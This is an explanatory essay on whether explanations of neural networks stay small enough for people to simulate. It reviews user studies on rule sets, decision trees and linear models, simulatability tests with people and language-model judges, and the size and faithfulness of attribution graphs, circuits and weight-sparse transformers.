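A list of rules can get longer without any step getting harder. The reader looks for the line that applies and uses it. Adding eight lines to a two-line explanation gives the reader more to search through, but no more variables to relate at once. By the measure Halford and colleagues proposed, the ten-line version may be no more complex.

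The results for new concepts are more relevant to explanations of neural networks. A rule set could define "windy" to mean that the alien is coughing or checking the news and then use "windy" in later lines, or it could write out "coughing or checking the news" each time. Participants had to use every concept to get the answer.

People were faster when the concepts were written out in the rules instead of named. A named concept works as a chunk only after the reader has learned it, and until then the reader has to look up what it means. Readers might also have to look up the supernodes in an attribution graph the first time they read it. In the later study, each named concept appeared only twice after its definition, and a name that recurs twenty times could well be worth learning. Lage and colleagues also suggest that the definitions just made the rules harder to scan, in which case highlighting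 might solve the problem.

The kind of question mattered more than the length of the rules. In the later study's experiment on length, people took 14 to 21 seconds longer to say what a change would do than to make a recommendation themselves. They were also less accurate, even though the question about the change had only two possible answers, which made it easier to guess. Premise 1 requires people to predict the effects of changes, so a test in which they only run an explanation once tends to overestimate how well they understand it.

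### Counting operations

Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, measured the size of a model by how many operations a computer performs to run it. In a decision tree, each question takes three operations: looking up a value, checking whether the tree ends there, and making a comparison. Reaching the end takes two more. A case that passes through $d$ questions therefore takes

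$$3d + 2$$

operations, which is 17 for five questions and 32 for ten.

The researchers gave 1,000 people three models each: a decision tree, a very small neural network and a logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a yes or a no. The instructions led people through the arithmetic, and they could use a calculator. The researchers analysed the answers of the 930 people who said they had really tried and who passed a simple addition check.

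After working out the model's answer for one input, participants saw a slightly different input and had to give the new answer. For the logistic regression and the neural network, they could still see their earlier calculations but had no blanks for redoing them. The researchers chose the inputs so that the model's answer changed half the time, so always repeating the earlier answer gave no advantage.

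| Model | Correct on the first input | Correct after the change | Correct on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |
| Guessing | 50% | 50% | 25% |

The 54% for the neural network was not significantly better than guessing. People had just gone through every calculation in the network, and 60% of them had got the right answer, but they still could hardly predict what a small change would do. Stepping through a mechanism once, with help, evidently doesn't give people enough insight into how it works.

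People took longer as the number of operations increased, and some spent more than half an hour on a neural network. Accuracy clearly fell as decision trees required more operations, but Slack and colleagues saw no clear trend within the other two kinds of model. However, people consistently failed on the largest neural networks, and the researchers suggested that people might struggle with models of more than 100 operations.

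This evidence doesn't establish 100 operations as a human limit. Only the neural networks were that large, so the cause might be something about neural networks other than the number of operations. Counting operations also leaves out how they depend on each other. A tree with thirty questions in a row would take 92 operations, but a person could answer the questions one at a time and forget each answer before moving on.

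### Two weights or eight

Premise 4 is about what happens when we explain the same system at greater length. The two studies of rule sets and the study of operations are flawed tests of it, because their longer explanations described more complicated systems. The ten-line alien, for example, had more complicated tastes than the two-line alien.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) came much closer to testing this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*. In four experiments, a total of 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with the help of a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. One version used only the number of bathrooms and the floor area, while another also used six other inputs, such as the maintenance fee and the distance from the subway.

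In the first experiment, each of 1,250 people saw either the two-input model or the eight-input model, with or without its weights, or saw no model. Everyone saw all eight facts about each apartment. For the main part of the test, the researchers chose ten ordinary apartments for which the two models predicted the same price after rounding, so the groups saw different explanations of the same predictions.

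People who saw the two weights were best at predicting the model's output. People who saw the eight weights were worst, and did worse than those who saw no weights and could rely only on the prices the model had predicted for earlier apartments. A second experiment, with lower prices and 750 new participants, produced the same pattern.

This is the best evidence here that adding to an explanation can reduce insight. The researchers predicted that the two weights would help most, but they noticed only afterwards that the eight weights had done worst, so the eight-weight result needs more caution. The replication makes it less likely to be a fluke. The eight-weight model also subtracted money for each additional room, which might have confused people regardless of the model's size.

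The result isn't evidence for a limit on interacting variables, though, because the inputs to a linear model don't interact. A bathroom added $350,000 to the predicted price however large the apartment was. The difficulty more likely came from doing eight multiplications and keeping a running total, or from looking at too many numbers. So an explanation can be too long for people even if it has no interactions.

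### When an explanation hides a mistake

The last apartments in the test were odd. One had a single bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model priced it $700,000 higher than it would have priced the same apartment with one bathroom. Someone who understood the model should have been able to see that this was too much.

In the first two experiments, people who saw the model's weights corrected its mistaken price less than people who didn't. The number of inputs didn't seem to make much difference. So the two-weight explanation made people better at predicting the model but worse at correcting its mistake.

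Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues thought people might be paying so much attention to the weights that they overlooked the strange apartment. In a fourth experiment, with 800 people and only the two-input model, some participants saw a message pointing out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. People who could see the weights again did worse than those who couldn't when there was no message, but the difference was not significant when the message was shown.

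The weights also made no difference in the third experiment, in which people estimated every price themselves before they saw the model. They may have noticed the odd apartments then, with nothing to distract them. Or people in the earlier experiments may have stuck too closely to their own guesses about what the model would predict.

Explanations can still help people find errors. The researchers chose the odd apartments by seeing from the weights that the model would overvalue bathrooms. But they were looking for a mistake and had time to think about what the weights implied, while the participants were pricing one apartment after another.

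### A threshold or a slope

People took gradually longer as the rules got longer and the number of operations increased. Their accuracy mostly stayed level or declined gradually. None of these studies established an explanation size beyond which people suddenly fail.

However, the designs could hardly have revealed a threshold. The studies of rule sets each used three lengths and fitted a straight line to the results. If people had coped equally well up to seven lines and then got much slower, the fit would still have shown a steady increase in time with each added line. Linear models were tested at only two sizes, so we know that eight weights were worse than two, but not what would have happened with four.

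The bar-graph experiment described earlier is still the clearest case of people reaching a limit, as they did no better than chance with five interacting variables. That experiment varied the interactions while controlling the amount of reading. The studies of explanation size mostly varied the amount of reading while controlling the interactions, so it is not surprising that they found slopes, and those slopes are not evidence against the bar-graph limit.

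Premise 4 still needs softening. If "no more insight" means that adding to an explanation stops helping at the same size for everyone, nothing here supports it. The apartment experiments give some support to the more modest claim that added detail can stop helping and can sometimes do harm, but that support comes from only one kind of model and from participants with no special training.

### Predicting before and after

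All of these experiments except the apartment study gave every participant an explanation, so they show how well people can use an explanation but not how much they learned from it. Simulatability tests measure how much people learn by having them predict a model's output twice, first without the explanation and then with it.

Hase and Bansal did this in 2020 with models that classified text or rows of a table, according to *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation* (Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues, 2026).

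For the counterfactual version, Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, write the two predictions as

$$\hat{y}^{(1)} = P(x, y, x') \qquad \hat{y}^{(2)} = P(x, y, e, x')$$

Here $x$ is the original input, $y$ is the model's answer to it, $x'$ is the changed input and $e$ is the explanation of the original answer. $P$ is whoever makes the prediction. The benefit of the explanation, $\Delta$, is the accuracy of the second prediction minus that of the first. For the 28 volunteers, $\Delta$ was 0.634 − 0.614, or 0.02.

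A small $\Delta$ can mean either that people already did well without the explanation or that the explanation left out what they needed. When the changed question replaced a word such as "all" with "some", the volunteers were right 82% of the time without the explanation and 84% with it. When the change contradicted something the original question took for granted, they went from 36% to 40%, which is still worse than tossing a coin. In these cases, the explanation often didn't cover the condition that had changed. One participant noted that the explanation applied "if all conditions align", and wasn't sure what the model would do once they didn't.

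How good an explanation looks can therefore depend on which changed inputs are used. People can score well by repeating the original answer if most of the changes don't affect it, and an explanation looks useless if it doesn't address the changes. A researcher comparing a short explanation with a long one should use the same changes for both, including some that only the longer one covers, because otherwise the extra length can't help even readers who understand all of it.

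### Language models as stand-ins

Many recent studies use language models instead of people, mostly because recruiting people is expensive and a thorough comparison may need thousands of predictions for each kind of explanation. Hong and Roth, for instance, used 1,204 pairs of questions about passages of text and tested several types of explanation for each of three models.

Language models don't imitate people very well on this task. Hong and Roth gave a language-model judge the same questions as the 28 volunteers, and its yes-or-no predictions matched theirs about 60% of the time, both with and without explanations. Random guessing would match half the time. Explanations also improved the accuracy of language-model judges by far more than the two percentage points the volunteers gained, although the judges answered a larger set of questions.

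A judge's score may also depend little on the explanation. In September 2026, Poché and colleagues reported that language models could often predict another network's output by doing that network's task themselves. Suppose the network reads short biographies and labels each person a dentist, a physician or a surgeon. A language model that can recognize a dentist's biography will usually predict the network's label correctly without using the explanation.

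The language models often scored over 70% without seeing any explanation, on tests where the network had got half the items wrong. To score 70% on 100 such items, a language model has to match at least 20 of the network's 50 wrong answers. The language models must therefore often have made the same mistakes as the network, perhaps because the same biographies mislead both.

Poché and colleagues also compared good and bad explanations. One method explained the "dentist" label with words such as "dentistry" and "teeth". Another gave words such as "scholarship" and "professor" as evidence against the label. Both methods averaged 71.2% on the group of labels that included "dentist". A person would surely have found the first explanation more helpful, so the test failed to measure part of what makes an explanation helpful.

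Replacing the labels with meaningless names such as "Class 1" stops the language model from guessing them from the biographies, but it also means an explanation can score well just by revealing what the names stand for. Poché and colleagues made a dummy explanation that did only this, in effect telling the language model that Class 1 meant surgeon. It beat all the real explanations of its type, even though it contained nothing about how the network recognises surgeons.

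The researchers do not claim that the language models ignored the explanations completely. Explanations produced small improvements with three of the four, most clearly on hard tasks such as telling anger from annoyance. The researchers recommend testing on more of the network's mistakes, using several language models, and always including a dummy explanation for comparison. People can take the same shortcut. The 28 volunteers were right 61% of the time before they had seen any explanation.

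### Readers without human memory

Even if a language model relied entirely on the explanation, its success wouldn't show that the explanation was small enough for a person to use. A person has to keep intermediate results in working memory while reading on, and can relate only about four variables at once. A language model can draw on every word of a long explanation each time it writes a word. Language models have limits too, but there is no reason to expect them to match a person's.

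Hong and Roth, in their comparison of explanation types, varied how many sentences of a passage the explanation marked as important. With one sentence marked, the language-model judge's predictions matched the model's exact answers 13.8 percentage points more often than with no explanation. With three, the gain was 16.9 points. Marking more sentences helped, but three sentences is very little for a language model, and we can't tell from this result when a person would stop benefiting.

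Adding to an explanation could also make it less useful to the judge. Naming the most important sentence produced a gain of 13.8 points, but when the explanation also named the most important words in that sentence, the gain was only 8.6. The addition was only a few words, so it can't have overloaded the judge's memory. Perhaps it led the judge to focus on details that mattered for the original question but not for the new one. People might make the same mistake, but an experiment on language models can't show whether they do.

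Some researchers replace the reader with a network that learns from the explanations. Nourbakhsh and colleagues trained small "student" networks to translate, using explanations of how a larger network had translated the same sentences. Each explanation contained a score for every pairing of a word in the original with a word in the translation. A 20-word sentence with a 20-word translation therefore had 400 scores.

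The student networks could use all of these numbers, and the best kinds of explanation improved their translations considerably, but no person could hold 400 numbers in mind. The explanations that helped the students most also tended to be those that another network could most easily reproduce, so the test seems to favour explanations that suit networks. That is fine if the explanations are meant to train a network or to be read by AI systems, but the test doesn't show whether a person could follow them.

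### The missing experiment

None of the studies in this section varied the size of a circuit or an attribution graph. They tested rule sets, decision trees and linear models, which are easier to take apart. A reader can usually deal with one rule or one branch at a time, and the inputs to a linear model don't interact. In an attribution graph, many paths may merge before the output, so people might lose track of a graph much smaller than the longest list of rules they could follow. Researchers have reported gaining insight from attribution graphs, but such reports don't measure how much they understood.

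As Premise 1 requires, the questions would also need to cover changes to components, not just different inputs. Researchers can check the answers by making each change and running the network.

Suppose an experimenter took one behaviour of one network and made several graphs of it, from forty components down to five, by removing the least important ones. One group of people would use a graph to predict the effects of changes to the network, and another group would make predictions without one. The smaller graphs would leave more out, so even a perfect reader would sometimes get the wrong answer from them. The experimenter would therefore have to measure both how often the graph implies the right answer about the network and how often people correctly work out what the graph implies.

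For example, a graph with ten components might give the right answer 80% of the time, and people might follow it correctly 90% of the time. If the two kinds of error are independent, and we ignore lucky guesses, people would be right about the network $0.8 \times 0.9 = 72\%$ of the time. A graph with forty components might give the right answer 95% of the time, but people might follow it correctly only 60% of the time, so they would be right 57% of the time. The larger graph would be a more faithful explanation, but people would learn less from it. These numbers are invented, and with real ones the best size could be five components or forty.

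## How large explanations of neural networks are

Published attribution graphs often have hundreds of components even after pruning, so one with forty would be small. Researchers usually summarise the graphs by hand before presenting them. To compare these explanations with what people can simulate, we need to know what researchers count as a component and how much of the network's behaviour the graphs leave out.

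### Finding a circuit

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) describes the usual method as a cycle. Researchers divide the network into components, propose what each one does, and test the proposals, often by changing components and measuring what happens to the output. If a test fails, they revise the proposals and try again.

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the circuit that Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, uses to make verbs agree with their subjects. The model should score "are" higher than "is" after "The parents", and "is" higher than "are" after "The parent". The gap between the two scores measures the behaviour.

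The direct way to test whether a component matters is to remove it and measure how much the gap changes. Removing a component usually means fixing its activation at its average over many inputs, so that it carries no information about the current input. Testing every neuron this way would take a separate run of the network for each one, so Arora and colleagues estimated the effects instead. They took pairs of sentences that differed in whether a noun was singular or plural, and measured how much each neuron's activation changed between the two. They multiplied this change by an estimate of how strongly the neuron affects the gap, and kept the neurons with the highest scores.

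They then removed everything outside the circuit and measured how much of the gap remained:

$$\text{Faithfulness} = \frac{m_{\text{circuit}} - m_{\text{nothing}}}{m_{\text{network}} - m_{\text{nothing}}}$$

Here $m$ is the average gap, measured with the circuit alone, with every component removed, or with the whole network. Suppose the whole network scores "are" 4.5 points above "is", and the gap is 0.5 with every component removed and 3.9 with only the circuit working. The circuit then accounts for 3.4 points of the 4-point difference, or 85%. This measure is narrower than faithfulness in general because it compares only outputs, so a circuit could score 100% even if nobody had correctly described what its neurons do.

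Arora and colleagues also ran the opposite test, removing the circuit and keeping the rest of the network. If the network still gets the verbs right, the circuit must leave out components that can do the same job.

About 200 neurons came close to a perfect score on both tests. In a separate test, Arora and colleagues started with the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, which have about 500,000 possible connections between them, and removed the weakest connections. They had to keep about 100,000 to get faithfulness above 80%.

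Earlier researchers often used larger components. In a well-known example, Wang and colleagues (2023) described a circuit of whole attention heads that GPT-2 small, an early language model, uses to identify indirect objects. Given "After Ann and Tom arrived, Tom gave a key to", the model should predict "Ann". Large components make an explanation shorter, but Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) point out in *Circuit Tracing* that each one plays many unrelated roles on other inputs. Marks and colleagues, who created the test of subjects and verbs, built their circuits from features instead. Arora and colleagues found that circuits made of features needed about as many components as circuits made of neurons.

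### Building an attribution graph

Unlike the circuit for verbs, which covers many sentences of the same kind, an attribution graph covers a single prompt. A much-studied prompt is "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which a language model should complete with "Austin".

Ameisen and colleagues first train a large set of features to reproduce what the network's neurons contribute at each layer. The training penalises having many features active at once. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model released in October 2024, the largest set had 30 million features. On average, about 235 of them were active for each token (a word or part of a word).

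The features copy the neurons imperfectly. When the researchers swapped them into a smaller research model with 18 layers, it produced the same next token as before on only half of the test prompts. For the prompt they want to explain, they therefore add fixed corrections, called error nodes, for whatever the features got wrong. They also fix the attention heads, so that each head draws on the same earlier tokens as in the original network. The modified network then gives exactly the same output as the original on this prompt.

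Error nodes make the arithmetic correct. They affect later features but have no inputs of their own, so nobody can trace where their contributions came from.

The researchers next calculate the strength of each connection by multiplying the activation of the earlier feature by a weight. A feature's total input is the sum of the strengths of all the connections into it, and the feature is active if this total is above a threshold.

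To prune the graph, they estimate how much each component influences the output along all paths. Suppose 60% of the input to the word "Austin" comes from a feature that promotes saying "Austin", and the other 40% comes directly from a feature for Texas. If the Texas feature also supplies 70% of the input to the first feature, its total influence is

$$0.4 + 0.6 \times 0.7 = 0.82$$

The calculation ignores whether a connection raises or lowers the feature it leads to. By default, the researchers keep the most influential components, which together have about 80% of the total influence, and then keep the connections that carry about 98% of the influence in the remaining graph. They say they chose these cut-offs by hand to balance keeping important paths with making the graph small enough to read.

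Finally, the researchers work out what the remaining features respond to, group similar ones into supernodes, and test the result by changing features in the original network. For example, if they suppress the Dallas features, the Texas features should become less active, and the answer should no longer be "Austin".

### From millions of connections to six groups

The graph for even a short prompt can have millions of connections before pruning. According to Ameisen and colleagues, pruning typically divides the number of components by about ten and the number of connections by about 500. The pruned graph often still has hundreds of components and tens of thousands of connections, which they consider too many to interpret at once.

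Two scores measure how much a graph leaves out. Completeness is the share of the components' input that comes from features in the graph, weighted by each component's influence. The rest comes from error nodes or features that pruning removed. The replacement score is stricter because it counts only influence that travels all the way from the prompt to the output through features in the graph. For example, if 80% of the input at each step comes from these features, only about half of the influence along three-step paths passes through them at every step ($0.8^3 \approx 0.51$).

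Ameisen and colleagues published the same graph at four sizes for a prompt that had the 18-layer model complete an acronym. The graph's completeness was 58% with 27 components, 70% with 55, 83% with 137, and 87% with 236. The last 99 components added only four percentage points, so a reader could reasonably leave them out, but no graph of readable size came near 100%.

Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations have since replicated and extended this work, as Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues describe on the website Neuronpedia. Much of the newer research uses Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, say that the model's graphs for short factual prompts routinely contain 600 to 5,000 features. Their graph for the Dallas prompt had 1,182 features. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026),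 in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, examined 15 Gemma 2 2B graphs that people had summarised by hand.

| Explanation | Components before summary | Components people grouped | Groups | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verb agreement, Arora and colleagues | about 200 | — | — | nearly 100% (faithfulness) |
| Acronym with default pruning, Ameisen and colleagues | 55 | — | — | 70% (completeness) |
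| Dallas in Llama 3.1 8B, Arora and colleagues | 257 | 23 | 6 | — |
| Dallas in Gemma 2 2B, Birardi and Paulo | 1,182 | 21 | 5 | 70% (completeness of the summary) |
| Average of 15 prompts in Gemma 2 2B, Patel and colleagues | about 585 | 33.7 | 6.6 | — |

To make the summaries, people grouped about 6% of the features in the 15 graphs and left out the rest. The summary of the Dallas graph in Gemma 2 2B had a replacement score of 30%, so 70% of the influence from the prompt to the answer passed at some point through something the summary doesn't show.

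Some of what people leave out is dull. In a graph for an addition problem, many features represent only the fact that the prompt is about numbers. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) calls these parts "boring" circuits, which the network needs but which don't explain why it answered, say, 95 rather than 94. Leaving them out makes sense if that is what a reader wants to know. However, Ameisen and colleagues deliberately didn't measure how much of the behaviour their simplified diagrams account for, and left it to future work to find a principled way to separate the interesting parts from the rest.

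The people making the summaries may have stopped at five to seven groups because that is close to the number of things people can hold in mind. But when Patel and colleagues had a language model group the features in the same 15 graphs, it produced an average of 7.1 groups from the 50 most influential features and 8.3 from the full graphs. A language model doesn't have a person's working memory, so the number may have more to do with the prompts, which are short and involve only a few ideas. It could also come from the language model's instructions to merge groups that meant the same thing.

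### Satisfying insight a quarter of the time

Lindsey and colleagues used attribution graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku on tasks such as writing rhymes and refusing harmful requests. They estimate that the graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They say that their published examples are successes, and that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

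The estimate applies to experts using software designed for the purpose. Lindsey and colleagues say that a trained reader can spot the key mechanisms in a graph in under ten minutes when the method works, and usually understands the overall picture within one or two hours. Less practised readers would presumably take longer and succeed less often.

Lindsey and colleagues tested their explanations rather than relying only on whether they found them satisfying. After choosing their labels and groups, they changed the features in the original network to see whether the predicted effects occurred. The effects mostly went in the predicted direction. But these tests are fairly coarse, because the researchers often changed whole groups of features at once, and usually tried the change over several ranges of layers and reported the one with the largest effect.

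Ameisen and colleagues tested the graphs more systematically on 20 prompts by removing each feature and measuring how the later ones changed. The correlation between the influence in the graph and the measured effect was 0.72. In other tests, they made the same change in the original network and in the version built from features. The two responded similarly one layer later, but the differences grew over the following layers. Even a reader who could simulate the whole graph would therefore make mistakes about the network, especially about effects many layers away.

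Ameisen and colleagues give several reasons why graphs fail, most of them unrelated to the reader's memory. One reason is that the method holds attention patterns fixed and doesn't explain why each head attends where it does. For the circuit that completes "Ada" with "Byron", an attribution graph would show that the earlier "Byron" led to the later one, but not how the second head found the earlier "Byron", which is the interesting part. The researchers had this problem with a prompt about an Aunt Sally. They also asked Claude 3.5 Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph traced the answer "B" to a feature for text that follows "(b)", but didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct.

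Error nodes can also hide the explanation. When the researchers used scrambled spelling to ask the model for malicious software, it refused. Nearly all the components for the scrambled words were error nodes, so nobody could trace what had led to the refusal.

The graphs also leave out inactive features, which can matter because they are off. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question. They are on by default, and familiar names switch them off. If the model invents an answer about somebody it only partly recognises, it does so because these features were off when they should have been on. To see this, researchers have to add the missing features to the graph themselves, usually after comparing the prompt with a similar one about an unknown person.

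Features can also be too specific. Ameisen and colleagues found twelve prompts that the model completed with "during", but no feature was active on all of them. Each feature was active on only some of the prompts, so anyone explaining why the model outputs "during" has to collect several features and decide that they belong together.

The last reason, that the graphs are complicated, is the only one we would expect from Premise 2. The estimate of one in four doesn't separate the failures by reason, so we can't tell how many of them a reader with unlimited working memory would have avoided. We therefore shouldn't treat the other three-quarters as evidence of a human limit.

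### What to count

The number of components also depends heavily on what researchers count as a component. Each layer of a language model mixes its neurons' activations together before passing on the results. Arora and colleagues found that, for the same network and behaviour, circuits were about a hundred times larger when they counted the mixed results instead of the activations.

The Dallas explanation for Gemma 2 2B started with more than four times as many components as the one for Llama 3.1 8B, although Gemma is the smaller network. The researchers used different kinds of components and different cut-offs for the two networks, so we can't conclude that Gemma uses a more complicated method.

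Explanations look more manageable when measured by depth. For an analogy about capital cities, Ameisen and colleagues report an average path of 2.3 steps from the prompt to the output, well within the six or so changes of state that Klein found in experts' mental simulations. But the paths are short partly because a single feature can affect many later layers. When the researchers limited each feature to one layer, the average rose to 3.7 steps, and one graph contained a seven-step path in which every feature represented Copenhagen. If the original network does work through such a chain, the shorter path is easier to follow but less faithful to the network.

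A reader can also follow one path at a time. The software that displays the graphs lets people click from one component to the next and return to earlier ones. Because the graph stays on the screen, they don't have to remember all of it. A path from Dallas to Texas to Austin is no harder to follow than a short row of pulleys.

Graphs become harder to follow where paths merge. A graph with 300 components and 30,000 connections, which is typical of the sizes Ameisen and colleagues describe, averages 100 connections into each component. The circuit for verbs has 100,000 connections among at most 1,000 neurons, so it also averages at least 100 per neuron. It is better to compare the limit of about four with these averages than with the total number of components, but the averages can still overstate how many parts interact, because inputs that simply add up don't interact.

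A feature's threshold makes its inputs interact, as in a neuron. If the graph shows each feature's total, a reader still needs only the total, the threshold and the strength of an input to predict the effect of removing it, however many inputs the feature has. But removing a component near the start of the graph usually changes many inputs to later features at once, and some of those features may switch off and change still more inputs. The reader then has to update each total before moving on, and can't get the right answer by following a single path.

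Even the simple Dallas example has this structure. Lindsey and colleagues found that the Texas features promote "Austin" both directly and through features for saying "Austin", and that the Dallas features also promote it directly. Removing the Texas features would leave the direct connection from Dallas in place, so someone who had followed only the path through Texas might overestimate the effect of removing them. Lindsey and colleagues found several different paths working in parallel on almost every prompt they studied.

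The summaries have few enough groups that a careful reader could probably work through the merges, but predictions made from them can still be wrong. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, one set of features computes the last digit and another computes the answer's approximate size. Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, and the model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 and 9 to get a last digit of 8 and kept the 9 at the front. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should make the model add 6 and 6 to get a last digit of 2 and answer 92, but it answered 91.

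## Design choices that keep explanations small enough to simulate

A small explanation is only useful if it still predicts what the network does. The summary of how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 is short enough to follow, but one of the predictions made from it was wrong. Any way of shrinking an explanation can cause errors like this, so researchers need to know how much accuracy it loses as well as how much work it saves the reader.

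### Leaving out components

Pruning reduces the number of parts, and each component a researcher adds back explains less than the ones before it. Ameisen and colleagues published their acronym graph at four sizes. The first 27 components each account for about two percentage points of completeness, and the last 99 each account for 0.04 points.

Completeness doesn't show whether pruning has removed the step we care about. Patel and colleagues tested this with 100 questions like the one about Dallas, where the model has to identify a state or country before it can name the capital. They pruned the graphs to roughly 40 to 80 features each, and 99 of the 100 still had a feature for the state or country. These questions are simple, though, and pruning this heavy might remove necessary steps from a longer chain of reasoning.

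Researchers can also prune an explanation to suit a particular question. Ameisen and colleagues suggest comparing several prompts of the same kind and leaving out the features they all share, such as the "boring" ones in addition problems. But a reader who isn't shown those features can't predict what would happen if one of them changed.

Both methods start by ranking or comparing components. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, by Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, instead treats choosing which connections to keep as an optimisation problem, which a computer solves by gradual adjustment, much as it trains a network.

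### Training networks with fewer connections

Pruning can't make a circuit smaller than the one the network uses, and ordinary networks tend to spread their computation over many connections. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) changed the network instead. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained small language models on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had only a few connections. This reduces interactions as well as parts, because fewer inputs can interact at each neuron.

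The researchers tested the models on 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that still did well enough when they held every other component at its average value. Circuits in a sparse model were about one-sixteenth the size of circuits in an ordinary, dense model that was about as good at predicting code. When the researchers removed the circuits and kept the rest, performance dropped severely.

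One task was to close a quotation with the same kind of mark, single or double, that opened it. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text, where it determines which mark comes next. The circuit has 12 components and 9 connections, but these counts make it sound harder than it is, because Gao and colleagues count a neuron that reads one number and writes one number as three components.

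Another circuit predicts whether a list ends with one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far, and outputs two closing brackets if the average is high enough. Suppose the signal is 1 for an opening bracket and 0 for anything else. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens average 0.2, but two among 40 average only 0.05, the same as one among 20. So the circuit should output one closing bracket instead of two when a nested list is long.

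Gao and colleagues found that it did, even with the whole network running, and that similarly capable dense models made the same mistake. They also got the model to close a simple list with two brackets by putting an unmatched opening bracket in a comment before the list. This is some of the best evidence that a small circuit can give people insight, since the researchers used the circuit to find errors they hadn't been looking for. But they chose which circuits to examine closely based on how simple the circuits looked, spent about a day on each, and removed some unnecessary components by hand.

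The circuits are parts of the network itself, so this method doesn't have to approximate the network with a set of features. But making the weights sparser without changing the model's size made it worse at predicting code. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights predicted better and had smaller circuits, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping circuits simple beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as equally capable dense ones, and the researchers don't expect them ever to match the most capable models.

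Gao and colleagues tried using a sparse model to explain a dense one. They trained the sparse model to match an already trained dense model layer by layer, and also trained a translation between the two models' activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model's activations, the dense model became much more likely to use the other mark. A second test, on a different task, had a weaker effect, and they call these results preliminary.

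A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse networks can be explained individually, which is far less common in dense networks. That could make each connection easier to understand, but it doesn't limit how many connections a reader has to combine.

### Shortening the paths

Information often passes through many layers of a network without changing much. If researchers train a separate set of features for each layer, the graph may contain long chains of similar features, like the Copenhagen chain, and the reader has to check every step.

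Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda used transcoders to approximate a layer of neurons with a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Before that, researchers had to trace each feature through many neurons, each with its own threshold, and the circuits often became too large to handle.

Ameisen and colleagues use cross-layer transcoders, in which each feature reads from one layer but can contribute to the output of every later layer. A single Copenhagen feature can then replace the whole chain, which helps explain why the average path was 2.3 steps instead of 3.7.

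Shorter paths also lose less along the way. For one prompt, completeness was nearly the same with both methods, 80% for cross-layer features and 78% for single-layer ones. But the replacement score, which requires features at every step, was 61% for cross-layer features and 37% for single-layer ones. The number of steps could account for most of this difference:

$$0.80^{2.3} \approx 0.60 \qquad 0.78^{3.7} \approx 0.40$$

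The path lengths don't come from this particular prompt, so the close match may be partly luck.

However, a cross-layer graph can leave out steps that the network takes. In the single-layer graph for the analogy about capital cities, Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and the two then keep strengthening each other through the later layers. The cross-layer graph doesn't show this. If the original network works this way, suppressing Denmark would also weaken Copenhagen, which someone who had seen only the shorter graph wouldn't expect.

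Cross-layer features also take a lot of computing to train. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training two million features for Gemma 2 2B takes about 210 hours on one H100, a high-end AI chip, and that training five million for the larger Gemma 2 9B takes about 3,800 hours.

### Limiting interactions

*Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles* (Pafla, Larson and colleagues, 2026) describes an imaginary clinic that uses a score to decide which patients with chest pain should see a heart specialist the same day. An abnormal heart tracing adds 1 point, raised troponin (a protein that a damaged heart releases) adds 1, and being over 65 adds 0.5. A clear cause unrelated to the heart subtracts 1. The clinic fast-tracks anyone with at least 2 points.

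A patient over 65 with an abnormal tracing has 1.5 points. If a test then shows raised troponin, the score rises to 2.5 and the clinic fast-tracks the patient. Raised troponin adds 1 point for every patient, so staff can work out its effect on the score without considering anything else. But they have to consider the other facts to predict the decision. If a patient's only other points come from age, the score rises from 0.5 to 1.5 and the decision stays the same.

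A model like this score is additive, which means that it adds up a separate effect for each input. Additive models are wrong when inputs interact, so a compromise is to allow terms for pairs of inputs but nothing larger:

$$y = b_0 + \sum_i f_i(x_i) + \sum_{i<j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

Each $f_i$ is the effect of one input, and each $f_{ij}$ is an adjustment for a particular pair. With eight two-valued inputs, there are 8 single effects and 28 pairs, compared with 255 effects if any combination can interact. Understanding any one term requires relating at most two inputs. But changing one input can alter its own term and up to seven pair terms, so it helps to keep only the pairs that matter most.

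Some systems don't fit this form at all. Suppose a light is on whenever an odd number of three switches are on, and every combination of switches is equally common. Flipping any switch always changes the light, but knowing the positions of only one or two switches doesn't help predict whether it is on. The best model with single and pairwise terms therefore does no better than chance.

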